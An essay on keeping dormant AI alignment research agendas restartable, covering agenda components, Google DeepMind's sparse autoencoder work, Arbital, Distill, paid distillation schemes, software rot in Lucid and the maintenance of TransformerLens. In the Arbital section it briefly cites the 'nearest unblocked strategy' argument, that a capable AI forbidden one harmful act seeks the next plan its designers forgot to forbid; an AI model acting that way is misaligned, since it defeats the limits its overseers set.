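# Low-cost ways to keep an alignment research agenda revivable

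## What has to survive for a research agenda to be restarted

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their designers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who oversee them. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numerical settings until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. What makes a system score well in training can fail or cause harm in other situations. Some researchers work on better training methods. Others try to read the internal workings of trained systems, or study mathematically what it means for an agent to have goals.

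A research agenda is a set of linked problems, methods and working assumptions that a group pursues over years. It gives researchers a reason to ask the question a single paper answers, and some idea of what to ask next. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, sorts a year's work into about 70 agendas. Its *Methodology* page acknowledges that these groupings are loose and can be based on similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Agendas are also small. Even for the fairly well-known agenda that applies lightweight interpretability tools to concrete safety problems, the survey estimates the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff.

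A group of that size can easily disappear when a funder changes its priorities, a lead researcher takes another job, or a laboratory closes a team. Gavin, who compiled an earlier edition of the survey, wrote that the live agendas had "changed completely" in the five years since he had entered the field, and he counted an agenda as live if even one person had recently worked on it. Some of that turnover was surely healthy, since people should stop working on ideas that fail. But opinions about which ideas are promising also change, and an agenda without a funder today may be wanted again in five years. Whether anyone can then restart it depends on what is left of the earlier work.

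### The five parts of an agenda

The most visible part is the problem statements, which describe what the group wanted to find out in terms precise enough for someone else to recognise an answer. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which had contributors from more than a dozen organisations, sets out such problems for the study of neural networks' internal workings.

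The results and methods must also survive, including the failures, which matter a great deal to a successor but which journals rarely print. If a group tries four approaches and publishes only the one that worked, its successors may repeat the three that failed.

An agenda also has working tools, meaning code, datasets, trained models and the instructions for using them. These may account for most of the money spent on an experimental agenda, though a mathematical one may have very few of them.

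Restarting an agenda also takes people who can judge which next steps are promising. Any agenda has far more possible next steps than anyone could take, and most would produce nothing useful. Researchers learn to recognize the promising ones largely by watching attempts fail, and they pass on some of that judgment through advice and supervision rather than in documents.

Finally, an agenda needs a way to bring in new people, such as a course, a mentor with time, or a position that a student can apply for. Without one, even a well-preserved agenda lasts only as long as the people who already know it stay interested.

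These parts are lost at different speeds. A paper on a public server can stay readable for decades, a code library may stop working within a few years, and the agenda can lose a person's judgement the day that person changes jobs. An agenda can therefore look intact, with every paper online, after the group has lost the ability to do the research.

### Active, dormant, abandoned and revivable

An agenda is active while people regularly produce new results on it. It is dormant when almost nobody is producing new results but its materials survive. It is abandoned when, in addition, nobody looks after those materials and nobody who knew them plans to return. These states can be hard to tell apart from outside. *Methodology* lists organisations that published nothing during the year but remain active otherwise separately from a "Graveyard" of agendas known to be inactive. For most of these, it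 reports asking people from the agendas about work it might have missed, which suggests that a gap in publications is weak evidence of inactivity.

A research agenda is revivable if it can yield new, competent results again within a stated time and budget once someone assigns people and money to it. The definition needs both limits because a capable group with enough time and money could rediscover almost anything. The restart cost is the money and time a restart takes, and the upkeep cost is the yearly expense of keeping a dormant agenda revivable. On a simple view, upkeep is worth paying for if its total over the dormant period is less than the saving it brings at the restart multiplied by the chance that anyone will want the agenda back.

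An agenda is archived if somebody can still retrieve its papers, code and data. This is a much weaker condition than being revivable, because unchanged code fails when the languages, libraries, hardware or services it relies on change (known as software rot), and a paper may leave out a trick that everyone in the original group took for granted. Being cited is a weaker condition still, because researchers can cite a work to show where an idea came from without rerunning the experiment or having any view about what should follow it. A work can therefore still be cited long after the last person able to reproduce it has moved on.

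### Three levels of survival: read, run, extend

Asking what a newcomer can do with what is left of a research agenda makes survival easier to compare across cases. A newcomer here is someone with general training in the relevant science who has never worked with the original group.

At the lowest level, the newcomer can explain from the surviving materials alone what the group was trying to find out, what it found and why it stopped.

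Being able to run the work means that a newcomer can get the old tools working on current computers and reproduce a known result. For a mathematical agenda, it means that they can reconstruct a proof and see where it uses each assumption.

An agenda counts as revivable only if a newcomer can extend the work, which means choosing a next step that an experienced researcher would consider worth taking, carrying it out, and getting a result that stands up to criticism.

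To read the research, a newcomer needs the problem statements and results, and to run it, they need the tools. To extend it, they need all of these plus judgement, which they can learn from the original group or bring from elsewhere. These abilities don't always build on each other, since many people can run a tutorial notebook without following the paper behind it. But if newcomers can read and run the work but not extend it, the project has preserved a record of the research rather than the ability to do it.

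### An example: sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that it was stepping back from basic research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method for splitting a model's internal activity into interpretable features. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number in the list seldom has one clear meaning. One hypothesis is that the model represents more features than the list has places, by storing them as overlapping directions. An SAE is a small additional network that tries to recover those directions. In the basic form given by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

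f = σ(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

Here x is the list of activations and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. The function σ sets weak values to zero, and the decoder builds x̂, its approximation of x, from a dictionary of directions, which are the columns of D. Researchers train the network to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second counts the active features, and λ sets how heavily each active feature is penalised. If training goes well, a few features account for each activation and a person can say what each feature stands for.

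By 2025 the team had put much of a year into sparse autoencoders (SAEs). To find out whether SAEs were useful, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and tested them on kinds of prompt that the training data did not contain. They used 4,046 training examples and 3,850 examples from the new distribution. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations. The probe separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly, scoring 0.999 on the new prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A classifier built on a single SAE feature could not fit the training set. One built on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team acknowledged that the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs, because it had used them to find and remove misleading patterns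 in the data, such as questions appearing only in the harmless set. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match SAEs at finding such patterns.

Citing similar failures by other groups as well as this result, the team said that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but was not committed to giving the method up. It said it might return if it saw an especially important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the method's core problems. Along with the negative results, Smith and colleagues published practical advice for anyone who carried on, such as adapting an existing SAE to chat data instead of training a new one from scratch. They also listed projects they would like to see, including a much cheaper way to train SAEs of acceptable quality.

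Much was already public. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for two sizes of its open language model Gemma 2, along with Mishax, a software tool used for much of that work. The collection is still available through Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation. In December 2025, nine months after the announcement, the team released a far larger collection. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that basic SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the new suite as a tool for the community. The suite covers every layer of ten Gemma 3 models and includes transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs but imitate a step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), producing it meant storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion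 parameters, which is too expensive to count as cheap upkeep. The case illustrates the three levels well, but it doesn't show an agenda restarting after a gap, because other groups kept working on SAEs throughout.

A newcomer can read this work. The technical paper explains the method from its equations up and lists open problems. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a public interactive demo for browsing model features, directs beginners to a gentler introduction built around the 2024 release. The team also said that ARENA, a training course for alignment engineers, would update its teaching material to use the new models. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) briefly explains SAEs and the Gemma Scope 2 suite to its own readers, a small sign that other researchers can understand the explanation and pass it on.

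Outsiders can also run Google's Gemma Scope 2 sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The trained weights are free to download under a licence that permits reuse, and the page for *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* explains how to load them with SAELens, an open software library. The sample code has blanks where the user must look up which SAE to load. A maintainer can explain this in a minute, but a stranger may need an afternoon to work it out. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used the released SAEs to audit the feature descriptions that practitioners rely on, running them on every layer of three Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

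People have extended the work too. Neuronpedia (2026) lists SAEs that a separate organisation, Decode Research, released in May 2026 for the newer Gemma 4 models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) used the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders and released others trained by its own team. The most ambitious extension is *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026), which replaced the encoder with a procedure that refines its answer step by step, so that overlapping features compete to explain the same activation. On one standard test, this method matched the 2024 Gemma Scope SAEs after training on about 6 million tokens (fragments of text), against 8 billion for the originals. That is relevant to the request for cheaper training, although computation may not fall in proportion, because the new procedure does more of it per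 token.

These authors were not newcomers, however. One of them, Bruno Olshausen, co-wrote the 1996 paper on sparse coding that SAEs derive from, and another, David Chanin, had co-written one of the benchmarks they used. They got the weights from Google DeepMind but brought their own judgement. The example is good evidence that strangers can read and run the work and that experts can extend it, but much weaker evidence that a stranger could extend it.

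A stranger restarting the work might not know which measure of progress the original team had stopped trusting. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a retrospective that Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues on the team published in December 2025, describes how they had measured progress during 2024 mainly by how accurately an SAE reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. They came to think that this had taught them little about whether the method was useful, and that practical tests had taught them far more. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, supports their suspicion. On artificial data whose true features were known, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. Somebody who inherited the weights, the code and the reconstruction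 score, but not this warning, could spend a year improving the score. The team did publish its warning, though a reader who thanked Nanda under the post remarked that "most people pivot quietly".

### Six low-cost options

Funders and researchers can keep an agenda restartable in six fairly cheap ways. These methods differ in upkeep cost, and each is meant to preserve a different part of the agenda, with some overlap.

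- Written explanations, or distillations, make existing research easier to learn without claiming new results, and so preserve the problem statements and the results and methods.
- Maintained code keeps the working tools usable, because a named maintainer repairs them as the software around them changes.
- A maintained problem list keeps the problem statements current by recording which questions are still open and which someone has answered.
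- Fellowships keep open the way in for new people, by taking a small group of trainees at regular intervals to work on one agenda under a mentor.
- A university post, with its students and courses, protects both experienced judgement and the supply of new people from the decisions of the original funder.
- Part-time researchers keep up the judgement about which next step is promising, since they stay in contact with the problems for a fraction of a full salary.

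## Written explanations: Arbital and Distill

A good explanation costs very little to keep once it is written, so distillation is a natural first thing to fund when an agenda is about to go dormant. The website Arbital and the journal Distill both aimed to explain difficult research well. Both stopped publishing years ago, but people can still read their articles.

### Arbital

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit known for its work on alignment theory, proposed Arbital in 2014 as a successor to Wikipedia. Each page would explain one concept, and software would arrange the pages into a sequence suited to what each reader already knew. The programmer Alexei Andreev began building it in January 2015.

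Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote for Arbital between 2015 and 2017. Yudkowsky contributed about 250,000 words, mostly on alignment, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, an announcement from February 2025. In many of his pages, he names a problem and explains why the obvious solution fails. In the page on the "nearest unblocked strategy", for instance, he argues that if designers forbid a capable AI to murder, it will find the next best plan that they forgot to forbid. Pages like this preserve an agenda's problem statements and some of the reasoning behind them.

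Andreev (2018), in *Arbital postmortem*, recalls that the company's founders doubted whether a site about AI safety alone would win general respect, so in 2016 they concentrated on mathematics. They found that almost nobody would write the intuitive explanations that everyone wanted to read. At its height the site had about a dozen regulars who wrote a few pages a week. Between 50 and 200 people read it each day, most of whom had followed a redirect from an older guide by Yudkowsky. The company raised $300,000 from about nine investors in August 2016. Andreev burned out early in 2017, and his two colleagues left after a disagreement about direction. He spent the rest of the year on a redesign, burned out again, then closed the company and arranged to hand the software to MIRI.

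Arbital's pages stayed online, but the site slowly stopped working. By June 2019 a volunteer, emmab, had copied it into plain web pages because the original was "unusably slow" (*Arbital Scrape*). One of the site's more prolific writers replied that he had asked for a copy of the data about a year earlier, and that Arbital's operators had told him it was too difficult. A reader noticed that emmab's first copy lacked a long dialogue on Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of prediction. The second copy, released with its source code, restored the missing pages (*Arbital Scrape V2*). GreaterWrong, an alternative interface to the discussion site LessWrong, also hosted a mirror. On the original site, people could no longer register or log in, and pages loaded slowly or not at all.

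In February 2025 the LessWrong team, working with MIRI, moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, which involved substantially redesigning LessWrong's own wiki. The team rebuilt Arbital's "lenses" (tabs holding different treatments of one subject), likes, custom previews and red links to pages that nobody has written yet. It also brought back claims, on which readers record how probable they think a statement is. LessWrong had once had a nearly identical feature that ran on another organisation's service, but had to freeze it when that organisation shut the service down. Arbital's guided paths and lists of prerequisites, which were central to Yudkowsky's original idea, were moved in read-only form, so they work on the old pages but nobody can use them on new ones.

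The team also picked about twenty pages as a starting point for readers and paid test readers to comment on its choices. It added notes, including one explaining that Arbital's term "context disaster" is now called misgeneralisation, meaning that an AI behaves well in training and badly elsewhere. A newcomer searching for the modern word could easily have missed the page. Even intact text needs occasional updates because the field's vocabulary changes.

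Readers mostly said they had gained access. One was glad of an easier way to reach "some important history", and another looked forward to reading the pages without bugs. A third wanted to dispute an argument about instrumental goals (goals an agent pursues as a means to something else), but pressing the comment button replaced the article with a prompt to suggest changes to the page. This reader at least wanted to argue with the content, which is often how new research starts.

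There is little sign that anyone has started new research from the recovered pages. The posts LessWrong lists as linking to the announcement are a reading list, a description of a new site feature and a monthly news roundup. This is weak evidence, since a researcher would be more likely to cite the page on a particular problem than the notice that it had moved. Mirrors had also let people read and link to the pages for years before the import, so it was not a clean restart. Arbital is good evidence that a stranger can still read an agenda's problem statements eight years after the institution behind them failed, but not yet that a stranger can extend the work.

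Arbital's history also suggests that its text took much less work to preserve than its software. A single volunteer kept the text available as plain web pages, while restoring the site's special features took a professional team. One commenter on the 2019 copy guessed that those features had added no more than about 30 per cent to the value of the writing.

### The research debt argument

Arbital's shortage of writers is consistent with the argument of *Research Debt* (2017), an essay by Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, and Shan Carter. The essay compares badly explained research to the shortcuts programmers take in a hurry, which save time at first but create more work later. Raemon's *Distillation & Pedagogy* reproduces the essay's list of the forms this debt takes. Some ideas lack a good explanation, and others are still in their first rough form. A field can also get stuck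 with bad notation, or produce so many papers that nobody can tell which ones matter.

Their argument starts from a trade-off between the author's effort and the readers'. An author who does the minimum leaves every reader to struggle separately, so a little extra care from the author can save a great deal of effort in total. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, so saving each of them one second would save about 28 hours.

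The same reasoning applies inside a research group. Suppose that each of N people explains their own work, at a cost of a hours, and spends b hours understanding each colleague's. One person's total is then

a + b(N − 1)

which grows with the size of the group. To take invented numbers, if a hasty explanation takes 20 hours to write and 5 to understand, each member of a group of 30 spends 165 hours. If everyone instead spends 40 hours writing and this cuts the reading time to 2, the total falls to 98. In a group of three, however, the careful explanations cost each member 44 hours and the hasty ones only 30. Olah and Carter think that when the burden grows too large, people protect themselves by specialising, and the field breaks into parts that cannot build on one another.

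They also argue that distillation is more than polish. A good explanation often changes the idea, by finding a better notation or a better way to divide up the problem, and this can take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. So a field cannot hand the job to people who know less, or expect one textbook author to do it all. They say plenty of people want to do this work, but it offers no career path because other researchers do not regard it as a real contribution.

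The argument needs some adjustment for a dormant agenda, which by definition has few readers. If only three people ever restart the work, fifty extra hours spent on the explanation would have to save each of them about 17 hours. That seems achievable for research that takes weeks to learn, but the margin is much thinner than for a popular blog post. A dormant agenda also has a deadline, because the original researchers can explain the work with far less effort before they leave than anyone else can afterwards.

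### Why Distill stopped

Distill's founders tried to fix the problem of credit by making it a journal. They expected universities and employers to take explanations and interactive articles more seriously if these counted as publications. Volunteer researchers edited it alongside their ordinary jobs. They gave some early articles more than 50 hours of help with diagrams, writing and structure, and every later article still took significant work. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) estimates that each piece needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist.

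Distill's editors announced a one-year hiatus in July 2021 and said they might extend it indefinitely, because they no longer believed in the original plan (Distill, 2021). They wrote that the more liberal institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, while the conservative ones ignored Distill's status as a journal. In their view, the obstacles for authors were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skill that such articles required, and a journal could supply neither.

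Being a journal also made it harder for Distill to credit its editors. An editor who spent tens of hours improving an article often deserved co-authorship, and authors sometimes offered it, but an editor who accepted could no longer judge the article independently. Critics already complained that Distill published too much by its own staff, and the editors held back several of their own articles that they thought would benefit readers. Editors were also supposed to mentor authors whom they might later have to reject. Several volunteers burned out, and reviews became slower.

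The editors considered finding successors but decided against it, partly because they felt protective of a "weird and idiosyncratic vision". They also worried that a half-hearted Distill would discourage other people from starting something better. Nearly four years later, Oderinwale still saw no successor.

Distill's essays are still online in 2026. Its licence lets anyone reuse the text and most of the diagrams, the source files are public, and authors can still use its article template. The interactive figures are software, so they can stop working, but the text around them would remain readable. As with Arbital, new explanations have stopped appearing, so an agenda that closes this year is unlikely to get a Distill article.

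Arbital had a similar difficulty with credit. Its team invited one person to write about mathematics, and he explained in a comment on Andreev's account of the project why he never did. On a question-and-answer site, he could see whom he was helping, and they thanked him. An Arbital page would have been more like a Wikipedia article, with no particular reader and little recognition, and it might have depended on other people's explanations that he had not checked. LessWrong's version of lenses partly addresses this complaint, because anyone who thinks a page is poor can write a rival version under a separate tab, and the tabs are ordered by readers' likes. This helps authors who want recognition from readers, but it doesn't provide a salary.

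### Paying people to distil alignment work

The obvious remedy is to pay people to write explanations. EA Berkeley, a student group, ran a contest for distillations of AI safety research. *Calling for Student Submissions* listed the criteria as depth of understanding, clarity and rigour, and advertised $1,250 for second place and smaller prizes of $500 and $250. The contest drew 48 distinct entries from 26 universities. Besides first prize, the organisers awarded second prize, six prizes of $500 and nine of $250, which comes to $6,500 at the advertised rates. The organiser spent roughly 60 to 80 hours on the contest, and other people spent about 70 more, including five judges who worked in alignment.

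The winning entry explained John Wentworth's research programme on selection theorems, which describe what kinds of agent a process such as evolution or training tends to produce. The organiser judged the contest mainly by the people found through it. Some entrants had never met the group before, and the winner seemed to be at about the right level for SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. That is a reasonable return on a small budget, although these results are little evidence of whether the explanations helped anyone do research.

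AISafety.info, an online collection of questions and answers started by the video maker Rob Miles, has paid for writing on a larger scale. *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship* offered up to five people $2,500 a month for three months of full-time editing in 2023. *Announcing AISafety.info's Write-a-thon* advertised a second round that July, with at least five places at the same rate. By October the site had 280 answers live and hundreds more in draft, according to *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*.

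If each round had five full-time fellows, their pay came to $75,000, or about $270 for each live answer. This figure is rough because volunteers wrote some of the answers and the fellows also worked on the drafts. The answers are mostly short summaries for people new to AI safety, with links to further reading. They would help someone find a dormant agenda but would not teach them to work on it. Explaining a single agenda's methods and failures would require a more expert writer and would probably cost much more.

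Language models have made short explanations much cheaper to produce. Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI safety written entirely by language models, had 641 pages in 2026. Its creator put the cost of a basic page at $3 to $6 and of a better one at $10 to $30. The page count doesn't show whether the pages are accurate. AISafety.info has a chatbot that writes summaries from a selected library of sources, and the site's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* warns that the chatbot sometimes makes things up and tells readers to check the links. In November 2025, Wikipedia adopted a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

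Errors of this kind are especially hard to catch in a dormant agenda, because the people who would have spotted them have moved on. Even so, whoever restarts an agenda in five years can cheaply have a model summarise the published papers the same day, probably better than today's models could. The model won't be able to summarise what nobody wrote down, so a funder with a few thousand dollars to spend before a team disperses would do better to pay its members to record what they tried, what failed and which of their own results they distrust.

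### What a restart gains from an explanation

Defenders of distillation can fairly reply that an explanation only has to make the work easier to restart, not produce new research by itself. On that view, it doesn't matter much that no known research has come from Arbital's pages, because nobody has yet assigned a team to restart the work they describe. The pages also cost so little to keep that even a small chance of saving somebody a month would justify them.

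I think this reply is right about the price, but it assumes that the explanations contain what a successor needs. Several distillations on Raemon's list cover single alignment agendas, and each would help a successor in a different way. Vanessa Kosoy's reading list for her learning-theoretic agenda gives a newcomer a starting point. A long review of research on natural abstractions, by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, covers the agenda's main claims and theorems and criticizes them. Somebody restarting that agenda would know from the first week which parts other researchers had already criticized. But neither Arbital nor the paid schemes measured how much faster newcomers learned with an explanation than without one, so the time saved is still a guess.

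The benefit to the writer is better documented. The AISafety.info team described its fellowship as a way into research as well as a source of answers, and the Berkeley contest was most useful for finding capable students. A team that is shutting down could hire a newcomer to write the distillation while the original researchers are still around to correct the drafts. This would leave behind a document and one more person who had learned part of the agenda from the people who built it. At the AISafety.info rate, three months of this would cost $7,500, and it would also take some of the researchers' time.

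## Interpretability software: Lucid and TransformerLens

To repeat the results of an experimental agenda, a newcomer needs working tools as well as an understanding of its documents. The basic tools of interpretability load a trained model, record its activations as it processes an input, and let the researcher change some activations to see how the output responds. Libraries usually do this with hooks, small pieces of code that run whenever the computation reaches a chosen point. Other tools draw a picture of what a single unit in an image classifier responds to. Researchers share a few libraries because writing these tools afresh for every experiment would be slow and would introduce new errors. If one of those libraries stops working, the experiments that depend on it can't be run either.

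### How unchanged code stops working

The code for an interpretability experiment is often short, but it depends on a lot of software that other people wrote and continue to change. The experiment fails when they remove or rename something it uses. Google Colab, which runs notebooks (documents that mix text with working code) on Google's computers, is a convenient example because its *Release notes* (2025) list upgrades by date.

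Google moved Colab to Python 3.8 in December 2022 and to Python 3.12 by August 2025. A new version of Python seldom breaks a simple script directly. It causes more trouble through libraries, because developers publish each library release for particular versions of Python, and an old release may have no copy that installs on a newer version.

The layer above the language is a numerical library, such as NumPy, TensorFlow or PyTorch, which does arithmetic on large arrays of numbers. In April 2025 Colab upgraded NumPy from 1.26 to 2.0, and a change in the first digit usually means that the developers have removed features that old code may use. Smaller upgrades can also cause trouble, as in August 2022, when Google upgraded TensorFlow on Colab from 2.8 to 2.9 and then reversed the upgrade after users reported problems.

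A model-loading library loads a model by name and makes it ready to run. For language models, this is usually Hugging Face's transformers library. The version on Colab went from 4.35 in November 2023 to 4.55 in August 2025, or about one numbered release a month. If the library's developers reorganise the parts of a model, a hook attached under a part's old name no longer works.

The model's weights are data, so they don't stop working the way code does, but the code still has to load the right file. It normally downloads the file from a server that somebody must keep running. Popular models also circulate in several versions. OpenAI's interpretability researchers gave the example of InceptionV1, an image classifier that had five versions.

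Finally, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic need a driver and Nvidia's CUDA software. Colab moved from CUDA 11.1 to 11.2 in October 2022 and had reached 12.2 by December 2023. Researchers with their own machines can put off such upgrades for a while. But a new GPU may require a newer version of CUDA than an old library supports, so a laboratory that replaces its hardware may also have to update all the software that runs on it.

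Google's hosted notebook service bundles all these layers, so beginners don't have to install them, but Google decides when each one changes.

### Lucid and its notebooks

Lucid was an early open-source library for looking inside image classifiers. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates its code repository to January 2018. Its best-known use was feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and changes the image, while leaving the model alone, until a chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. In symbols, it searches for

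x* = argmax aᵢ(x)

where x is the image and aᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i when the model sees it. If the result is full of wheels, the unit probably detects wheels.

Lucid's developers published notebooks to accompany several articles in Distill, so readers could go straight from an explanation to the experiment. Carter (2019) announced another set for activation atlases, which map many of a network's internal patterns in one picture. The atlas for "great white shark" showed water and triangular fins, as expected, but also something like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the model was confusing the red stitching on a baseball with the shark's open mouth. When they pasted a patch of baseball onto a picture that the model had classified as a grey whale, the model changed its classification to great white shark. Anyone could open these notebooks in Colab with one click and look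 for similar mistakes.

Lucid's developers built it on TensorFlow 1 and never adapted the main version to TensorFlow 2, which Google released in 2019. In the README, Lucid's volunteers told Colab users to work around this by adding `%tensorflow_version 1.x` before loading TensorFlow, and said they could not offer much technical support.

On 11 August 2022, Google removed support for TensorFlow 1 from Colab, and the extra line stopped working. A reply in the Google developer forum thread *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab* advised users to install the old library themselves, which worked for a few months. In December, with Lucid's own code still unchanged, Google moved Colab to Python 3.8. TensorFlow's developers had published version 1.15, the last of the old series, only for Python 3.7 and earlier, so the same installation command now failed. Google offered the previous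 environment as a fallback only until the middle of that month.

The Lucid tutorial installs exactly version 0.2.3 of Lucid but does not fix the version of TensorFlow, the library most likely to break it. This made the problem harder to see, because the tutorial looks as though it controls its software versions carefully. Lucid's package did not list TensorFlow as a requirement because TensorFlow came in separate versions for computers with and without a GPU, and naming either could conflict with the one a user already had. The README recommended using whichever version was already installed, which on Colab eventually meant TensorFlow 2.

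Ecosyste.ms lists Lucid's repository as archived and last changed on 6 February 2023. People can still copy the code, but nobody can change it there. Somebody has since modified a copy to work with TensorFlow 2, giving Colab's change as the reason, which shows that an outsider could repair at least some of the code. However, a newcomer who follows a link in an old article reaches the original notebook and has no obvious way of knowing that the repaired copy exists.

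Saving the whole environment would have prevented much of this. Google has published lists of Colab's exact packages since September 2022. Since June 2023 it has also published the complete environment as a Docker image, a file from which another computer can recreate the same software. Colab now lets users choose some older environments, and *TF-AT*, a notice to students on the forum of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, tells them to select the July 2025 version when newer packages cause trouble. A closing group could save a Docker image of its environment at almost no cost. Running the old software would still require a machine with a compatible GPU driver, which the image does not contain.

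### Lucent, Microscope and their imitators

The method behind Lucid has lasted better than its notebooks. Programmers with no connection to Lucid's team adapted the library to PyTorch under the name Lucent and tried to recreate some of the original notebooks. Their example loads InceptionV1, chooses a unit and draws its picture in a few lines. They described Lucent as "pre-alpha", meaning an early draft that users shouldn't rely on. Google's decision about TensorFlow 1 did not affect Lucent, because PyTorch is a separate library, but Lucent's users depend on somebody adapting it to new versions of PyTorch.

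According to InfoQ (2020), OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020, a collection of ready-made visualisations of every significant layer and neuron in eight widely studied vision models (OpenAI's announcement gives the number as both eight and nine). OpenAI made the visualisations with Lucid and estimated that covering a network systematically could take hundreds of GPU hours. Because the visualisations were already made, a researcher could examine a neuron in seconds instead of minutes.

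Microscope also gave every neuron its own web address. If somebody claimed that a neuron detected cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, readers could follow links to all three and judge for themselves, but only while OpenAI kept the pages running. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope was still online in August 2026, but this is little evidence that Microscope still works, because it is at a separate address. A successor should therefore test its links and save the images they need.

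Other people have rebuilt parts of Microscope without OpenAI's help. *Feature Visualization*, by Shin, is an interactive collection of more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units, made with the technique from the 2017 Distill article of the same name. *conv2d0 · Channel 0* is part of a separate microscope for the same model, which pairs each synthetic image with the ten photographs that activated the neuron most strongly and shows which part of each photograph mattered most. Neither site claims a new scientific result. The article and the model's weights were apparently enough for outsiders to run the method again after the original code had stopped working on Colab. This was an unusually easy case, because feature visualisation needs one famous model, one short formula and modest computing power, and anyone can compare the resulting pictures with the originals. An agenda with an obscure model or a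 complicated training procedure would be much harder to rebuild from its papers.

### How TransformerLens found its maintainers

TransformerLens does for language models some of what Lucid did for image classifiers. It lets researchers attach hooks at named points in a model, store the activations at those points and replace one activation with another. Neel Nanda created it and then moved on to other work, including Google DeepMind's sparse autoencoders. Unlike Lucid, it has had a named maintainer since then, and a second maintainer has already replaced the first.

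In *TransformerLens 2.0*, Meyer describes how he came to maintain the library. He was a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience who had become interested in AI safety within the previous nine months. At the end of March 2024, Joseph Bloom, the developer of SAELens, asked him during a chat whether he would like to maintain TransformerLens, and he began part-time in April. Many pull requests (changes offered by outside contributors) had been waiting for a reply for some time. Within a month he had dealt with all of them and merged about 30, from around 20 people. Because he was not a researcher, he spoke to about a dozen users to find out what they needed.

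By 2025 Meyer needed money to finish a major redesign. On Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, he asked for $10,000 for two months of his own time and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. If donors gave the full $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of the year. Nanda had suggested that Meyer apply, and paid for two months. Nanda disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his own projects would benefit from the work. Meyer later reported that he had funding for full-time development until the end of the year.

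Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, a supporter, commented on the request that over 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. The full request came to less than $60 per repository. That makes maintenance look cheap, though the count doesn't show how many of those projects were still in use. Another commenter, Callum McDougall, called the library invaluable for creating the ARENA training course. The same monthly wage would be much harder to justify for a dormant agenda, whose library may have three users. Whether to budget for it depends on how much work the library needs.

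Meyer had to step back early in 2026, and Larson became primary maintainer that February. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) explains that he had worked with Meyer on several complex projects in an earlier job and that Meyer had introduced him to the library. Larson had followed the redesign since the summer of 2025 and contributed code since the autumn, so he already knew the software when he took over. Meyer then helped him finish the release.

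Larson and Meyer both came to their projects through a personal connection instead of a public search. Both were software engineers by training, which is encouraging for anyone trying to preserve a tool, because engineers are easier to find than people with experience of a particular research agenda. Larson's handover was much safer than Meyer's because he had several months to learn while his predecessor was still working. Bloom's conversation with Meyer worked out well, but the backlog suggests that the library had gone without enough attention for some time. Both successors could also draw on an active community that reported bugs and offered fixes, which a dormant agenda would not have.

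### Why upkeep grew with the number of models

In versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens, the developers rewrote every supported model in a single common design, so that an interpretability method written for that design would work on all of them. For example, for 20 methods and 24 model families, writing each method separately for each family would take 480 pieces of code, whereas the common design would take 44, one for each method and one for each family.

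The drawback was that somebody had to write another implementation for every new model family. Contributors also had to check that the rewritten model's outputs matched the original's, because any difference could distort an experiment without anyone noticing. Small models were easy to test automatically, but the smallest Llama model had 7 billion parameters, too many for routine tests. The workload therefore depended on how many models other companies released, which the maintainer couldn't control. Meyer expected the problem to grow exponentially, and Larson writes that support did fall behind, with more and more users asking for particular models.

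In 2024 Meyer described several possible solutions, including separate plug-ins for new models and a general wrapper around the Hugging Face originals, but he thought it very likely that none of them would be the answer. Version 3.0, which Larson released in April 2026, uses a wrapper that leaves the original Hugging Face model in place. A small adapter for each architecture records where to find its attention, normalisation and other standard parts. TransformerLens then attaches its hooks to those parts under the same names for every model.

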